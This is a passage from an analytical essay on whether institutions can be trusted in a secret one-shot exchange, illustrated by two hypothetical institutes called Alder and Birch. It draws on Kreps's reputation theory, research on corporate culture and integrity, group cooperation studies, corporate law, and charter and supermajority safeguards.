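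Somebody still has to decide how to apply the principle. As Itoh explains Kreps's theory, this authority usually goes to the party that is better informed and has more reason to protect its reputation, so employers tend to have it rather than employees. The same reasoning suggests that if Alder had a famous name and Birch did not, and they could ship on different days, Birch should ship first.

Kreps did not think that he had completed the theory. Kreps concluded that economists still needed a framework for dealing with the unforeseen.

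### Why a good name does not help in secret

In this model, a name is valuable because future partners will deal only with a firm that has never cheated. Each partner meets the firm once, but the firm plays a repeated game.

Suppose others would learn of a breach with probability *h*. Cheating then gains the firm 1 and costs it *hp* on average, so honesty pays if *hp* is above 1. A firm whose name is worth $50 million should be honest if the chance of exposure is more than 2%, but for a firm whose name is worth $2 million the chance must be more than 50%. In the exchange between Alder and Birch, *h* is zero, so even the most valuable name would give neither of them a reason to ship.

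Few large organisations can be 98% sure that a breach will stay secret, so Kreps's argument may explain a great deal of honest dealing between parties who never meet again. In those cases, the firm can be trusted because it has something to lose later, so the argument doesn't solve the one-shot dilemma.

Even where breaches become public, trust may never begin. If no partner trusts the firm, its name is worthless and its owner has no reason to protect it, so distrust is also an equilibrium. According to the notes on *Kreps (1990)*, the trusting equilibrium is the most fragile, and honest conduct never improves a reputation in the model. A name keeps its value until the first abuse and then loses all of it. If everyone knew which owner would be the last, the argument would fail by backward induction, because that owner could not resell the name and would cheat.

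### Staff who keep faith when nobody is watching

A culture could help in a secret exchange if it changed what people wanted, but in Kreps's 1990 theory it changes only their incentives. Guiso and colleagues contrast this with the economist Geoffrey Hodgson's view that a corporate culture can lead people to internalise norms. Kreps later moved towards that view and, according to Itoh, argued that orthodox economics should accept that a person's desires can change.

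Suppose Alder's dispatch manager has spent twenty years in a place where people who break their word do not get promoted. She may release the crate without working out what Alder would gain by keeping it. Guiso and colleagues give this as a reason for a firm to make a principle a "value", which staff always respect instead of weighing it against profit. Announcing the value may also attract recruits who find it easy to live by. If the value takes hold, the manager has an ordinary motive to ship on Monday, as someone prone to guilt does in Frank's theory.

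An organisation also finds it harder than an individual to cheat in complete secrecy, because its own staff have to carry out the plan. Legal penalties require proof that would satisfy a court, but colleagues can shun someone for conduct that they have merely seen. Guiso and colleagues argue that managers who fear a collapse of the firm's norms will be reluctant to exploit long-serving employees. The same fear could protect Birch. If Alder's board cheats, its employees learn how little the board's word is worth, and the loss of their trust may cost Alder more than the $1 million it gained. (Alder would then be cooperating for the sake of its future dealings with its staff, so this too changes the game.)

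However, employees might not mind. They could regard a promise to a colleague as binding but a promise to a foreign institute as a bargaining move, and admire a director who came home with two instruments.

A board also cannot create a culture by passing a resolution. Itoh cites work by Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson on firms whose managers know they are behind, know what to do and try hard, but still cannot get the organisation to do it. One cause is that staff lack a clear, shared understanding of what the managers want. Leaders may have some influence just by expecting good conduct, since Critch and colleagues cite research in which members of organisations came to conform to their leaders' expectations. But the cooperative affidavit assumes that both institutions already have the right culture, and acquiring one could take years.

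### Whether groups cooperate less than individuals

In 2003 Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined 130 experimental comparisons and found that groups generally compete more with other groups than individuals do with other individuals. They attributed the difference to greater greed and fear. The difference was larger when group members had to reach a joint decision, as a board does, and smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate, which is mildly encouraging for institutions with conditional policies.

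For those policies to work, groups also have to act on what they expect of each other. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results on trust and cooperation in social dilemmas. Some studies measured trust by asking about people in general, and others by asking players what they expected their partners to do. General trust had an average correlation of 0.26 with cooperation, compared with 0.58 for expectations about the partner. The table breaks down the results for expectations.

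| Type of interaction | Number of results | Average correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Between individuals | 122 | 0.60 |
| Between groups | 20 | 0.43 |
| One-shot | 94 | 0.58 |
| Repeated | 46 | 0.58 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with an index of 0.33 | 31 | 0.65 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with an index of 0.50 | 18 | 0.45 |

The index measures how mild the conflict of interest is. It is the payoff from mutual cooperation minus the payoff from mutual defection, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. With the standard payoffs it is 2/4, or 0.5, so the exchange between Alder and Birch is one of the milder games, in which expectations predicted cooperation less well.

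The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so expectations account for about 36% of the variation in cooperation between individuals and about 18% of the variation in cooperation between groups. If this reflects how groups decide, a convincing forecast that Birch will ship may influence Alder's board less than any one director acting alone. An institution that resembles DUPOC should respond strongly to such a forecast.

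The difference is not firmly established. It rests on 20 results for groups, and it was not statistically significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.083) when Balliet and Van Lange controlled for the size of the conflict and other features of the studies. The correlations also do not show that expecting cooperation causes it, because people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others will too. A laboratory group usually exists for an hour or so and has no charter, handbook or dispatch manager. The experiments therefore suggest how groups behave when no policy binds them, which is better evidence that Alder needs a policy than that a policy would fail.

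### Rules on paper and values on a website

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because the outside world expects them, whether or not the rules help with the work. Following every rule would get in the way, so organisations *decouple* the rules from daily practice. They also minimise inspection or make it ceremonial, because serious inspection would expose the gap.

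Decoupling can produce a sham policy without anyone intending it. Alder's board may sincerely adopt a rule of shipping to cooperative partners while the dispatch office keeps deciding as before. Birch's inspectors would find no secret orders and catch nobody lying. If funders began to reward institutes for having such a rule, more institutes would adopt it as a formality, and Birch could infer even less from its presence.

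A dishonest firm can advertise integrity on its website as easily as an honest one. Guiso and colleagues tested whether such stated values mean anything. In 2011 they read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. 85% had a section on corporate values. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70% each. Advertising integrity had no detectable correlation with profitability, stock market valuation or the frequency of class action lawsuits, although firms that advertised it did have more satisfied customers. An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), found that advertised values were also uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, shared.

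Guiso and colleagues then used employee surveys from 679 firms that had applied for a place on a list of the best American employers between 2007 and 2011. Employees answered anonymously, and a typical firm had 244 respondents. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far "Management's actions match its words" and whether management was honest and ethical in its business practices.

Happy employees may give high marks to everything, so the researchers controlled for answers to questions largely unrelated to integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. A firm that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had a ratio of stock market valuation to assets that was 0.19 standard deviations higher, and profitability that was 0.09 standard deviations higher. The version published in 2015 reaches the same general conclusions. These are correlations, and success may make managers look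 more honest.

The survey implies that Birch should ask Alder's staff and ignore Alder's website, but it measured how managers appeared to their own employees, who deal with them every day. It did not test how the firms treated strangers in secret. Alder's staff might also answer differently if they knew that a $2 million gain depended on their answers. Birch would learn more from a survey carried out before anybody proposed the exchange.

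Insiders can disagree, too. When Greg Smith resigned from Goldman Sachs, he wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw "virtually no trace" of the culture that had made him love the firm. Guiso and colleagues note that the staff surveyed still considered Goldman one of the 100 best employers. An inspector who interviewed only Smith would have reached a very different conclusion from one who read only the survey.

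### What can change before the crate leaves

Smith seemed to blame the decline he saw on Goldman's change from a partnership to a publicly traded company. Guiso and colleagues found survey evidence consistent with a broader pattern of this kind. Public firms scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones, though firms that had received venture capital showed no such drop. Their explanation is that share prices are slow to reflect the value of integrity, so managers who want a high share price today invest too little in it.

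The gap is too small to help Birch judge a particular firm. If scores follow a bell curve, a private firm would outscore a similar public one only about 56% of the time. But if the firm changed owners between the inspection and the exchange, that would be a good reason to inspect again.

Staff turnover is a more common problem. Suppose six people at Alder can each stop the crate, and the inspectors are satisfied that all six would follow the policy. If each has a 2% chance of leaving before the exchange, and half of all replacements would ignore the policy, there is a 94% chance that nobody stops the crate. If the exchange is a year away and each has a 20% chance of leaving, the chance falls to 53%. That is still enough for a partner who requires one third, but not for one who requires 90%.

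Turnover does less damage where the culture is strong, because recruits learn the principle from those who stay. In Kreps's model, even the owners change every year, and they stay honest only to protect the firm's name. That incentive is absent when the exchange is secret, so Birch has to rely on whoever is in the post on Monday.

Leaders can also override a policy without replacing anyone. The dispatch manager may be trustworthy and still obey an order from the chairman. Inspectors therefore need to find out who can give her orders and whether she has ever refused one.

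### Promises that the law may not allow

Directors' legal duties to the organisation and its owners may conflict with a promise to an outsider. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to uphold a merger agreement that gave a company's board no way to withdraw when a better offer arrived. The court held that the directors' duties to shareholders did not permit them to bind themselves in this way.

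Suppose Alder is a company, and on Monday a shareholder asks why it is about to give up a $1 million instrument when no contract requires it to. Courts usually leave business decisions to directors, and Alder's directors can reply that the policy earns shareholders $2 million they would not otherwise get. This is a good defence of adopting the policy, but once Birch has committed itself, shipping the instrument costs the shareholders $1 million. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about whether to assess the disposition or the act, and a judge might have to decide the same question. If Birch's lawyers expect the judge to consider only the act, they will advise Birch not to rely on Alder's policy.

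Competition law is a greater obstacle when the parties are rivals. Two firms that both keep their prices high may be cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, at their customers' expense. Avoiding a formal contract would not make this lawful, because European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. An affidavit in which two rivals predicted their own high prices would be evidence against them, and the records of their mutual inspection might be too. Alder and Birch face less legal risk, because exchanging instruments harms nobody else.

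### Charters, supermajorities and slow procedures

In some ways an organisation is easier to read than a person, because a board usually has to call a meeting, take a vote and issue instructions to change course, whereas a person can change their mind in a second without leaving a trace. Critch and colleagues describe the changes that institutions make to themselves as "potentially legible".

Suppose Alder cannot keep its instrument without telling four people, and each has an independent 10% chance of letting this slip to Birch in time. Birch would then find out 34% of the time, which is just above the one third needed to deter a late change of plan. A lone owner would have to tell only the carrier. The calculation fails if the chairman can choose four discreet people.

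A supermajority rule makes a change of plan less likely. Suppose Alder has nine directors, and each has a 40% chance of favouring a breach. If they decide independently, a simple majority will vote for it 27% of the time, but at least seven of the nine will do so only 2.5% of the time. The benefit shrinks if directors persuade one another. If they always end up agreeing, there is a 40% chance of a breach under either rule. Birch's inspectors should therefore ask how often the directors have voted against each other, as well as how many votes the rules require.

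A charter can protect the policy itself. A British company, for example, needs 75% of the votes to amend its articles of association, and it can set stricter conditions for changing particular clauses. Anyone can read the articles in a public register. If Alder put its shipping policy in such a clause and required three weeks' notice of any amendment, it could not lawfully change the policy over a weekend. This might work even though no court will enforce a deal between the two institutes, because a court in Alder's own country could enforce its charter.

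But someone has to ask the court to act. Alder's shareholders normally have the right to complain when the company breaks its own rules, but they gain from this breach. The charter would bind Alder more firmly if it gave an outsider the power to intervene. For instance, an outside director with no stake in Alder's profits could have sole authority to cancel a shipment after the manager has released it.

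Ordinary outside directors may not be enough. Guiso and colleagues examined several measures of corporate governance, including the share of company insiders on the board, shareholders' rights and executive pay. Only the presence of a large shareholder, with at least 5% of the shares, had a statistically significant relation to integrity, and firms with one scored lower. This doesn't show that a director with a specific veto would fail, but the presence of independent directors on Alder's board should not by itself reassure Birch.

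Devices that make it hard for Alder to cheat can also make it hard for Alder to protect itself. If inspectors discover on Sunday that Birch has cancelled its carrier, Alder cannot wait three weeks for permission to hold back its crate. The charter should let the dispatch manager stop the shipment at once if documented evidence shows that Birch will not ship. Stopping it for any other reason should require the outside director's consent.
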